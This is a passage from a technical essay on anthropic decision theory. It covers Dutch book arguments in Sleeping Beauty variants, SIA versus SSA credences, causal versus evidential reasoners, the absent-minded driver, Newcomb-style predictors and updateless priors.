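for every centred world c. Motzkin's transposition theorem, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that exactly one of the two systems has a solution. So if the bookmaker cannot find his payoffs, the weights exist. Adding the last equation over all the centred worlds in state h gives λ_h = Σ μ_v × n_h(v), because her credences in that state sum to 1. Rescaling the μ's so that they too sum to 1 turns them into M.

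In Duplicate Sleeping Beauty, let m be the weight that M gives to Heads. The permitted credences in Heads are m on Sunday, m/(2 − m) on Monday, m again after "room 1" and, if m is below 1, 0 after "room 2". We can also calculate the m that each of a theory's credences requires.

| Theory | Sunday | Monday | After "room 1" | Required m at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
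| SSA, among Beauties now in that world | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2, 2/3, 2/3 |
| SIA over whole histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Simple Bayes at every moment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |

Only SIA uses one value throughout. A bookmaker can exploit the mismatches in the other rows. For example, against SIA over whole histories, he can offer a bet on Sunday that pays −11 on Heads and +6 on Tails, then offer each Beauty a bet on Monday that pays +9 on Heads and −4 on Tails. She values each offer at 1/3, but her total loss is 2 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

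Satisfying the martingale condition does not protect an agent here, since SSA and whole-history SIA both satisfy it. SIA violates it on Sunday night, as we would expect from Armstrong's impossibility result. A causal agent with a shared account can therefore use the same reweighting rule at every moment and remain coherent, even though her credence in Heads falls predictably from 1/2 to 1/3.

In the usual argument for the martingale condition, the agent buys a bet today and reverses it tomorrow at different odds. If the coin lands Tails, two Beauties reverse the bet, so to break even, each must give Tails twice the weight relative to Heads that it had on Sunday. The argument therefore requires a causal agent to violate the martingale condition when she is duplicated. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano goes further and argues that the thirder's answer fits into the standard Bayesian framework when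 the original problem is represented correctly.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine m. With m = 2/3, Beauty gives Heads 2/3 on Sunday, 1/2 on Monday and 2/3 in room 1, and no bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit. She refuses the first bet in the Sunday–Monday book because it is worth 2/3 × (−6) + 1/3 × 7 = −5/3 to her. A halfer can therefore keep 1/2 on Monday if she is 2/3 confident on Sunday that an untossed fair coin will land Heads, but few halfers want that. Once both sides agree on 1/2 for Sunday, Monday's credence has to be 1/3.

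As with the prior in ordinary Bayesian theory, an agent can start from many different choices of M and avoid a sure loss with any of them. M need not match the physical chances, which leaves room for a version of SSA. Suppose the reference class always contains every agent at every moment, so that Duplicate Sleeping Beauty has three members under Heads and five under Tails. SSA then divides the prior for Heads by 3 and the prior for Tails by 5, so m is 5/8. Beauty gives Heads 5/8 on Sunday, 5/11 on Monday and 5/8 in room 1. These credences avoid a sure loss because the reference class never changes, whereas in the table's version it changes overnight. *Simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* calls SSA easy to exploit under CDT, but it assumes a credence of 1/2 on Sunday.

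Avoiding a sure loss is a much weaker requirement than betting well. The same post objects that SSA responds to "dummies", copies who learn that they are dummies and whose choices have no effect. Suppose one ordinary agent exists however a fair coin lands, and Tails also brings eight dummies. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA gives the ordinary agent a credence of 0.9 in Heads. She therefore accepts a bet that wins 1 on Heads and loses 8 on Tails, even though its ex ante value is −3.5. If she never bets at other odds, she has not fallen for a Dutch book, because she can still win.

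An agent can even set m to 1 and be certain of Heads on Sunday. Her credences after reading "room 2" are then unconstrained, because M gives no weight to any world where she could read it. She will take a bet that pays nothing on Heads and loses 100 on Tails. This is a weak Dutch book, meaning that she can lose but cannot gain. A similar proof shows that her credences avoid weak Dutch books exactly when they come from an M that gives every populated world positive weight.

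### Adlam's objection

Emily Adlam argues in *Against Self-Location* that rationality does not constrain an agent's credences about which agent she is, given full knowledge of the world. If so, a Monday Beauty who supposes that the coin landed Tails may divide her credence between the two rooms however she likes.

The theorem gives a reply, since it requires her to divide it evenly. Suppose she gives Heads 1/3, "Tails, room 1" 1/2 and "Tails, room 2" 1/6. A single bet is enough to exploit her. It loses 1 under Heads, wins 2 under Tails in room 1 and loses 3 under Tails in room 2. She values it at

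1/3 × (−1) + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × (−3) = 1/6,

so she accepts. Under Heads the account loses 1. Under Tails both Beauties accept, and the account gains 2 and loses 3. With equal credences in the three possibilities, she would value the bet at −2/3 and refuse.

This argument constrains credences about who one is more tightly than credences about the world, because it requires the even split but allows M to vary. The argument also supports Elga's first premise, that Monday and Tuesday are equally likely given Tails, without relying on how alike the wakings feel.

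However, the reply depends on the shared account. If each Beauty keeps her own winnings and cares about nobody else's, one of them gains 2 under Tails, and no agent is bound to lose. Adlam holds that for purely selfish agents it can be ambiguous whether a number measures how likely one is to be a certain agent or how much one cares about that agent. The reply does not apply to selfish agents, since it is only that a common goal removes the ambiguity. Someone who thinks that a credence about one's location should not depend on what one cares about can still object that the bet shows only how to serve the common goal, not where one probably is.

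### Whose money is it?

The Sunday–Monday book also depends on what happens to Beauty's money when she is copied. If the researchers copy her purse along with her, each Beauty under Tails has the 7 from Sunday, loses 4, and ends up 3 ahead. If they instead split the 7 between the two, each ends up 0.5 behind, and the book works.

This defence is harder to use in the original problem, where one woman has one bank account throughout. A commenter on *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* offered a related defence of Lewis's halfer. The commenter argued that a Beauty who knows it is Monday should refuse a bet that wins $11 on Heads and loses $19 on Tails, because her later self will have the money either way. She should accept the same bet in units of meal quality, because only the Monday Beauty eats the meal, and under Heads she makes up more of the whole person. The post's author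 replied that Sunday's and Monday's meals would together be 3 units worse however the coin landed, and saw no reason to care twice as much about a Monday meal under Heads as about one under Tails when the drug will erase the memory of both.

### Evidential reasoners

Hitchcock's Dutch book does not work against a halfer who uses EDT, because she counts both bets under Tails and so values the bet offered when she wakes at −5. Conitzer reports a proof by Briggs (2010) that causal thirders and evidential halfers, the two pairings of credence and decision theory that count the wakings exactly once, are immune to Dutch books.

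Briggs also gives a Dutch book against evidential thirders, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* restates. Before she sleeps, Beauty accepts a bet that pays +15 on Heads and −15 on Tails. At each waking, she accepts another that pays −20 on Heads and +5 on Tails. These figures leave out the tiny sums that make each bet attractive. Because she expects to win 5 twice under Tails, she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. In total, she loses 5 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

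A halfer might therefore conclude that CDT is at fault, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* argues that CDT is not suitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. But this defence does not help Lewis's halfer. The later bet in the Dutch book against her comes after she has learned the day, so she makes it only once in either world, and it has the same value under EDT as under CDT. EDT can protect only halfers whose credence stays at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday.

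Conitzer then shows that evidential decision theory does not protect even halfers from a sure loss if what Beauty sees can differ between wakings. In his example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The bookmaker offers her a bet on the second coin before the experiment, and another each time she wakes in a white or black room.

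| | Second coin: Grey | Second coin: Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| Bet in a white or black room, each time | −24 | +9 |
| Number of times she makes it | 1 | 2 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The bet before the experiment has an expected value of 1, so everyone accepts it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely worlds contain exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders agree that each of those three has probability 1/3. The second coin came up Opposite in two of them, so a causal reasoner values the new bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it.

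An evidential reasoner notes that white and black play the same role in the story, so if she accepts the bet in a white room, she would surely accept it in a black one. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. She reasons the same way in a black room, so she loses 2 however the coins land.

Conitzer traces the mistake to a biased selection of worlds. A policy of accepting in black rooms loses money only in the world where Monday is black and Tuesday is grey. Seeing a white room rules that world out, so the agent counts the policy's gains in black rooms but not its losses. Before the experiment, always accepting the later bet has an expected value of 1/2 × (−24) + 1/2 × 18 = −3.

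*simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* discusses a 2024 draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer that rules out the example by stipulating that a choice in one information state gives no evidence about choices in any other. Under that stipulation, an agent who combines EDT with FNC can follow the best policy. But the stipulation is hard to justify for an agent who knows that she reasons identically about white and black rooms. The post favors CDT with SIA partly because its results need no such assumption, but acknowledges that it has no decisive argument against the alternative.

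Adopting EDT also creates a problem for the ordinary argument for conditioning, which normally assumes that an agent bets at odds that match her credences, as a causal reasoner does. Bob would still be exploited under EDT if nobody else's choice were linked to his. But in a universe large enough to contain copies of him, we would have to work out again which bets he would accept under EDT.

### When payoffs don't add up

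The theorem adds the payoffs of separate bets. Korzukhin's *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes a generalised Sleeping Beauty case in which a causal thirder can lose for sure. Korzukhin combines this case with Hitchcock's book to argue that CDT is at fault whatever Beauty's credence, because CDT lets outcomes she knows to be impossible influence her choice. *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* replies that the payoffs in this case are not additive and that the thirder is not compelled to lose. She may settle on accepting or rejecting, depending on how she deliberates, and both choices are stable.

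*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* gives a reason to distrust such cases as tests of belief. Beauty wakes three times, remembers no earlier waking, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she uses CDT and assumes that her two other choices match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her prize from $200 to $300 if the other two are Left, and from nothing to $100 if they are Right. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have brought $200. She gets the smaller prize even though no coin is involved and nobody disputes her credences about the day.

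Now a biased coin decides which game she plays. With probability 99% she plays the original game, and with probability 1% she instead receives $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times in either case, so she should be 99% sure that she is playing the original game. With that credence she still presses Right, and her expected prize is $99. If she had the two probabilities the wrong way round, she would press Left every time, and her expected prize by the true odds would be 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = $201. Her expected prize is more than twice as large with the wrong belief because that belief happens to prevent her from failing to coordinate with herself.

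The Dutch books against halfers have additive payoffs, so they are better evidence about credences than these games are. The proof also treats each n_h(w) as a fixed number, so it covers only bets that leave the number of copies unchanged.

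## Choices that change how often they are faced

An agent's choice can change how many times she faces it. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Before setting out, a driver plans her trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads to her home, worth 4. If she drives past both, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second she will not remember having passed the first.

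She has only one information state on the road, "at a junction", so her policy is a single number p, the chance that she drives on whenever she reaches one. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the ex ante value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. If she cannot randomise, her best plan is always to drive on, which has a value of 1. Following earlier work by Isbell, Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every definite plan only if the same information state can occur twice in one history.

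Suppose that worlds differ in two random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each junction, and that the driver continues at a junction if its number is below p. Her policy doesn't affect the prior over these worlds, but it does affect n_h(w), the number of junctions she reaches, which is two if the first number is below p and one if it is above. A fixed count was one of the conditions under which a causal reasoner who uses SIA makes the updateless choice, so we can't assume that she will make it here.

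### Credences at a junction

The driver reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips. If she counts visits, as in SIA, her credence that she is at the first junction is 1/(1 + p). Under the best policy this is 3/5, and her credence that she is at the second is 2/5. Piccione and Rubinstein use these credences because they match the frequencies she would find over many trips.

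Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a halfer's rule, which gives each complete trip its ex ante probability and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip. The first junction then has probability 2/3. They show that someone who follows this rule can lose money on average. Suppose she faces either one decision or two, with equal probability, and cannot tell the three possible decisions apart. She will accept a bet that wins $1.10 in the one-decision case and loses $1 otherwise. If she gets this offer at every decision, she ends up either $1.10 ahead or $2 behind, with equal probability. This example, published three years before Elga's article, has one or two decisions, like the awakenings in Sleeping Beauty. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view about which rule is right.

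With SIA's credences, the driver's expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 8/5 when she reaches a junction, although she knew that she would reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, show that a similar change can happen to someone who has no control over the car. Their passenger rides in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each junction, and he cannot tell the junctions apart. Before the trip, he gives a probability of 1/4 to reaching the end of the road. At a junction he gives it

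2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

He would therefore refuse to pay $30 before the trip for a ticket that pays $100 if he reaches the end of the road, but he would buy the same ticket at that price at a junction. Buying one at every junction he reaches has an ex ante value of $5, so he benefits from the predictable change in his credence, as Beauty does when she bets at each waking.

### Two calculations from the same credences

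Suppose the driver has planned to drive on with probability 2/3. At a junction, she considers what to do there, assuming she follows the plan at the other junction.

- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Drive on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

The two acts are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

Now suppose that she chooses a new p for this junction and any later one, still with credences of 3/5 and 2/5. She maximises

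3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5. This looks better than the 8/5 she expects from her plan, but the ex ante value of p = 1/3 is only 1. If she repeats the calculation with the credences that fit her new policy, she moves to 1/2, then to 5/12, and finally settles at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent policy, meaning that no other policy for the rest of the trip looks better at a junction. Yudkowsky, in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, calculates its ex ante value as about 1.19.

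The two results differ because the second calculation counts one decision twice. Consider a small increase in p. At the first junction, driving on is better than exiting by 4 − 3p, the value of arriving at the second. At the second, which she reaches with probability p, driving on is worse than exiting by 3. The total effect per unit of p is

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is zero at 2/3. When she evaluates one act at a time, she weights the same two effects by her credences and gets (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is also zero at 2/3. When she re-optimises the whole policy, she counts the change at the second junction once as a later decision that she controls from the first, and again as the decision she may be making now. Her total becomes (4 − 9p)/(1 + p), which is zero at 4/9.

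Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, conclude there is no paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what she does there, and must take her behaviour at the other junction as given, even though she knows the same reasoning applies there. They call a policy action-optimal if she cannot do better by changing only what she does at her current junction, and p = 2/3 meets this test. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same test in their original paper, crediting discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, but they thought neither way of reasoning was valid in every case.

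Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when she will soon be in identical circumstances. The question is fair for a causal reasoner, but it does not support the figure of 1/3. A resolution made at the first junction cannot affect the second, because she will have forgotten it. If her decision is evidence about what she does at the other junction, it is evidence about an earlier junction as much as a later one, so she has no reason to keep her credences at 3/5 and 2/5 while she varies p.

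They also describe a device that would let her control the later junction. At each junction, a program computes her policy and asks whether to carry it out or to replace it, for the rest of the trip, with a program that drives on with some other probability. Suppose the original program drives on with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. If she expects to keep the original at the other junction, replacing it is worth 9/5 to her and keeping it 8/5, which they present as another variant of the paradox. But the device also gives her a crude memory, since she knows whenever it asks that she has not yet replaced the program. If she replaces it with probability 1/4 each time it asks, the ex ante value is

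1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 × (1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 2) = 11/8,

which is more than 4/3. Always keeping the program is therefore not the best policy in this version, and her updated calculation was right to reject it.

### Letting the credences change with the policy

An evidential driver who uses SIA expects to act alike at both junctions and adjusts her credences to whatever p she is considering. She then maximises

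2 × (4p − 3p²) / (1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Dai's forum post about the exchange, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, drew a comment that derives this figure and rejects it. According to the commenter, the formula gives the right odds for bets offered at every junction, but it is the wrong thing to maximise, because it counts trips that reach both junctions twice although they pay only once. This is the extra factor of n_h(w) that Christiano's evidential reasoner also introduces.

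Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend p = 0.53. They treat seeing a junction as new information, because it tells the driver that she did not leave at the first exit. They also prove that she avoids a Dutch book of a certain form exactly when her odds of ending up at home or the motel, rather than in the dangerous area, double at a junction. But a driver who keeps to p = 2/3 also meets this condition, since her odds are 2 to 1 in the bar and 4 to 1 at a junction. The Dutch book argument therefore supports the credences, but 0.53 depends on the further decision to maximise the updated expectation.

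The table compares the policies a driver can settle on.

| Credences | What she varies | p | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | One act | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| SIA | Both acts, with credences fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| SIA | Both acts, with credences adjusted | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Halfer's rule | One act | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Halfer's rule | Both acts, with credences adjusted | 2/3 | 1.33 |

As with Beauty's bets, a causal reasoner needs SIA to reach the best policy, and an evidential reasoner needs to do without it.

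### Why the best policy endorses itself

Call a policy self-endorsing under CDT with SIA if, in every information state it reaches, each act it might select has the highest expected value on SIA's credences, given that she follows the policy on every other occasion. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. Suppose that the policy sometimes selects act a in some state, and that act a′ looks better there. Shift a small probability ε from a to a′. To a first approximation, the ex ante value changes by

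ε × Σ P(c) × [v(c, a′) − v(c, a)],

where the sum runs over the occasions c on which she might be in that state. P(c) is the probability that the policy leads to c, and v(c, a) is her expected payoff if she does a on that occasion and follows the policy on all others. Dividing each P(c) by their sum gives SIA's credences. The change therefore has the same sign as the difference she calculates after updating. If a′ looked better to her, the shift would improve the policy, so the policy was not optimal.

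An act may change how often she faces the choice later, but v already includes this effect. The proof ignores only the combined effect of changing her act on two or more occasions, which is proportional to ε² or smaller. It also doesn't require payoffs to add across copies. Jessica Taylor proved a version of the result in 2016 for what she called memoryless environments, in which an agent's act depends only on what she currently observes. These environments can represent the absent-minded driver, as well as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

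The proof requires that the driver can randomise. If she must choose one act for certain, always driving on is the best plan, but under it she has a credence of 1/2 in each junction, so exiting looks worth 2 and driving on only 1. If she always exits, she knows that she is at the first junction and would rather drive on, so neither policy is self-endorsing. Schwarz analyses this version in *Lost memories and useless coins*, and Milano and Perea summarise his answer. A causal driver finds driving on less attractive the more she expects to do it, so her deliberation may end in indecision, while an evidential driver drives on.

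The result can also fail if an agent's situations do not sort into separate information states. For example, a driver might recognise the first junction when she is there but, at the second, be unsure which one she has reached. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption that situations sort this way and constructs a case in which the best plan is not action-optimal.

The converse of the theorem is false, and a change to the driver's payoffs shows how badly it can fail. Let the first exit be worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. The ex ante value is then

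1 − p + 2p²,

and the best policy is always to drive on, for 2. Three policies are self-endorsing:

- Always drive on. She is at either junction with probability 1/2, and exiting is worse at both.
- Always exit. She is certain to be at the first junction, and if she drove on she would exit at the second for 0.
- Drive on with probability 1/4. Her credences are 4/5 and 1/5, and both acts are worth 4/5 to her.

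The last policy has an ex ante value of 7/8, the lowest for any p. It passes the test because the slope of the ex ante value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. CDT with SIA therefore permits the best policy without requiring it. An evidential driver who keeps the prior avoids both bad policies here, because she considers changing her act at both junctions together. She can still settle on a bad policy when the choices fall in different information states. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a person who forgets her own earlier move and would do best to go right both times. If she expects to go left each time, she can't do better by changing only one move.

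### How hard the best policy is to find

The ex ante value of a policy is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to acts, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses this to compare three tasks.

| What the agent looks for | Property of the polynomial | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An ex ante optimal policy | The highest value anywhere | NP-hard, even to approximate |
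| A self-endorsing policy under EDT, keeping the prior | The highest value when only the probabilities in one information state may vary | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| A self-endorsing policy under CDT with SIA | No small change in one state raises the value to first order | CLS-complete |

A fast general method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a wide range of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. CLS ("continuous local search") is a class of problems that always have a solution, which repeated small improvements can find, though perhaps slowly. Computer scientists generally expect the hardest CLS problems to be easier than NP-hard problems.

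*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the comparison to games with several players and examines whether CDT is better suited to agents with limited computing power. CDT may help these agents narrow the search, since the best policy is always among the self-endorsing ones. But they must still compare the candidates' ex ante values, and the hardness results suggest that no quick method will always identify the best one.

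One commenter on Dai's post argues that the driver's credences cannot guide her decision, because she must decide how to act before she can work out how likely she is to be at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein raise a related difficulty. In Savage's theory of rational choice, a state of the world does not depend on the agent's act, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what she did at the first. The theorem leaves this difficulty unresolved, since it shows only that once she has the best policy, her credences will not give her a reason to abandon it.

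### Predictors that run no copies

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can take the closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. Under CDT, she should normally take both, since her choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether she would do better if she believed she might be a simulation inside the predictor.

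If the predictor runs one perfect simulation of the agent, she assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation. Taking one box then adds $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs $1,000 if she is real, for an expected gain of $499,500. This calculation requires her to care about the real agent's money even if she is the simulation.

Now let the predictor be right only 75% of the time. We can model this with a coin. On Heads the predictor fills the box at random, and on Tails it simulates her and follows her choice. The number of agents is one under Heads and two under Tails, as in Sleeping Beauty, so under SIA she has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation. Taking one box gains her

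1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ 332,667 dollars.

The ex ante values are $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for both, a difference of $499,000. Dividing this by 3/2, the expected number of times she chooses, gives the same figure, about $332,667.

Oesterheld and Conitzer had studied problems of this kind in 2022, in which everything that depends on the agent's choice does so through exact copies of her. Other people's decisions may depend on hers less directly. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to make the same choice twice without remembering the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

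F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can treat Theodora as someone who, for each choice, simulates her three times, then follows the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora chooses twice, so there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, and Dorothea's credence that she is real is 1/7. With these credences, the best policy is self-endorsing under CDT.

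This construction works only for certain polynomials, because any result that depends on a fixed number of independent acts has a probability that is a polynomial in p. It cannot reproduce F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1), which describes Theodora in a second version of the story. Cooper and colleagues show how far other methods can go:

- If F is continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it ever more closely, and some sequence of self-endorsing policies for those models approaches the set of ex ante optimal policies.
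- If F is differentiable, one can choose simulations that match its slope at the policy in question. Every ex ante optimal policy is then self-endorsing, although other policies may be too.

For differentiable F, they also define a rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, which assigns the credences without any simulations and allows the same policies. It works because the test for a self-endorsing policy depends only on how the ex ante value responds to a small change in p, and the slope of F contains all the information about Theodora that the test requires.

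If F has jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make the best policy acceptable to CDT. Suppose a predictor fills the box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least 0.9. Her best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 0.9, which is worth $1,000,100. No fixed number of simulated choices can show for certain whether her probability is 0.9 or slightly less. The positive results also require that acts at different times are independent once the policies are fixed.

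Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything she believes will act exactly as she does, even a prediction in someone's mind. This would extend SIA to versions of counterfactual mugging in which Omega runs no simulation. But someone who thinks a credence should reflect where she probably is has little reason to accept the extension. If Theodora merely resembles her sister, no simulation of Dorothea exists, so the slope of F is an odd measure of the chance of being a simulation.

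### A rival who anticipates the policy

The agents so far have had no rivals. If another agent responds to an agent's policy, there may be no pair of policies that are each ex ante optimal given the other. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Isbell and Kuhn had found games with imperfect recall in which no such pair exists, and Philipp Wichardt published a simple two-player example in 2008.

One version of Wichardt's game has two copies of Alice, who share an information state and cannot communicate. Each must go to coffee shop A or coffee shop B. Alice gains 5 if her copies meet, but loses 1 of this if Bob is at the same shop. Bob wants her to do as badly as possible. If each copy goes to A with probability q and Bob goes there with probability r, Alice's ex ante value is

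q² × (5 − r) + (1 − q)² × (4 + r).

Both coefficients are positive, so any mixture is worse for her than the better of the two definite plans. She should send both copies to A if r is below 1/2 and both to B if it is above, and at exactly 1/2 the two plans are equally good. But Bob will go wherever both copies are sure to go, and then they should go to the other place. The two players' policies are therefore never both ex ante optimal.

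Under CDT, the game does have stable outcomes. If everyone goes to A, Alice gets 4, and a copy who went to B alone would get nothing. Bob has no reason to move either. Both copies would gain by moving to B together, but under CDT each takes the other's choice as given. An evidential Alice expects her copies to move together, so for her the game has no stable outcome. If both copies could see the same coin toss, they could meet at A on Heads and at B on Tails. Bob could then only guess where to go, and Alice would expect 4.5.

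## Which prior an updateless agent should start from

The ex ante value of a policy depends on the prior. On Sunday, Beauty holds the prior that the formula calls for, so if she makes a plan that evening, it is clear which prior to use. Most agents learn of updateless choice when they already know a great deal, including that they exist. An agent who follows SIA has by then reweighted the prior. She can either use the original prior, though she may never have held it, or keep her present credences and stop updating.

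### Two prices for one coupon

Armstrong's coupon, which pays 1 if the coin landed Tails, shows what depends on the choice. The figures in this example simply apply the earlier formulas and do not come from the authors discussed below. Suppose Beauty wakes on Monday in the duplicate case, follows SIA, gives Tails 2/3, and only then becomes updateless. The researchers will offer the coupon to every copy at price x, and she values the total that the copies receive. From her reweighted prior, buying is worth

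2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3,

so she pays up to 4/5. From the original prior she would pay up to 2/3. If she counts only her own purchase, the reweighted prior gives 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x, and her limit is 2/3 again. The gap between 4/5 and 2/3 comes from the squared weight of an agent who counts her copies twice.

So when Beauty first becomes updateless relative to her present credences, she still chooses as an evidential reasoner with SIA would. Their choices can differ once she gets more evidence. Suppose that on Tuesday the researchers offer a second coupon, but only to a Beauty who has read "room 1".

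| Prior she has fixed, and what she counts | Highest price on Monday | Highest price on Tuesday, room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prior, total over copies | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday's SIA credences, total over copies | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Monday's SIA credences, her own purchase only | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A Beauty who keeps updating would pay up to 1/2 on Tuesday, because SIA doubles the weight of Tails on Monday and reading "room 1" halves it again. A Beauty who fixes her prior on Monday and values the total keeps the doubling but doesn't apply the halving. She therefore buys at a price of 0.60 in room 1. The ex ante value of buying is 1/2 × 0.40 − 1/2 × 0.60 = −0.10, so by that standard she would have done better to keep updating on Tuesday.

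Whether 4/5 is a mistake depends, as in Psy-Kosh's problem, on what one averages over. Take a price of 3/4 on Monday and 100 experiments, half of them Heads. Each Heads experiment loses 0.75 and each Tails experiment gains 0.50, so the average per experiment is −0.125. But there are 150 Beauties, and 100 of them are in Tails experiments. Averaged over Beauties, the total in one's own experiment is

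(50 × (−0.75) + 100 × 0.50) / 150 = 0.083.

A Beauty who buys at 3/4 can accept that the experiments lose money on average and still say that, on Monday, she should expect to be in one that makes money.

### Losses from a position one does not occupy

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that she is entitled to say this. DiGiovanni starts from the Dutch book against evidential thirders, in which Beauty takes one bet on Sunday and another at each waking. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, when she has nothing to update on yet, she can see that the two bets together lose money, and she will commit to taking only the first. If she can't commit herself, she wakes with a credence of 2/3 in Tails, and the second bet looks good whether or not she took the first. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to refuse it, since she is no longer choosing between plans that cover both bets.

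He treats counterfactual mugging the same way. An agent who can commit before the toss should commit to paying Omega, but one who is "born into" the problem, and first hears of the offer after the coin has landed Heads, should keep her money.

Critics of this combination often hold that a belief is justified only if it guides action well. They ask in what sense Beauty accepts the update if she will bind herself on Sunday to act as though she had not updated. DiGiovanni answers that EDT ranks only available acts. A commitment removes some acts, so a bound agent does not contradict her later credences by doing something they would not have favoured. Her credences still guide any decisions she has left to make.

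He also thinks people have reasons for beliefs apart from bets. Someone who faced only one decision in their whole life, with no long run of bets, would still need to judge how likely things were. And if Beauty had to choose her update rule to suit her decision theory, switching from CDT to EDT should change her credence in Heads from 1/3 to 1/2, though she has learned nothing about the coin. Becoming selfish would have to change it too. In Carlsmith's parallel, someone who wants to take only one of a predictor's transparent boxes doesn't have to believe that the boxes are opaque. An updateless Beauty can likewise have credence 2/3 in Tails and still set her price from the original prior.

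### An argument for the weights that does not use bets

DiGiovanni's positive case breaks the evidence "I am in information state h" into parts. For a world w with N(w) observers, of whom n_h(w) are in state h,

P(I am in state h | w) = P(I exist | w) × n_h(w) / N(w).

The fraction assumes that, given only that I exist in w, I am equally likely to be any of its observers. The first factor is how likely I was to exist in w. If any world with suitable conditions was bound to contain me, this factor is 1 and the result is SSA with all observers in the reference class. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, N(w) cancels and the result is SIA. DiGiovanni finds SSA somewhat more compelling than SIA.

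The derivation depends mostly on the equal chances. Someone can reply that "I" refers to a particular person, so there was never any chance about which observer I would be. Combined with a guarantee that I exist, this leads back to deleting the worlds that contain nobody in state h. One commenter objected that DiGiovanni gives no argument for preferring the equal chances, and DiGiovanni claims only that they are plausible. The derivation shows what a person must accept to get the SIA or SSA weights, but it will not persuade a reader who thinks, as Armstrong does about Sailor's Child, that finding oneself in existence is unlike being picked at random.

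DiGiovanni also turns the demand for good bets against those who decline to update. In an example he adapts from Carlsmith, ten people stand in a room with their eyes closed. If a fair coin lands Heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands Tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $(1 + C) on Heads and loses $1 on Tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth

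1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 1

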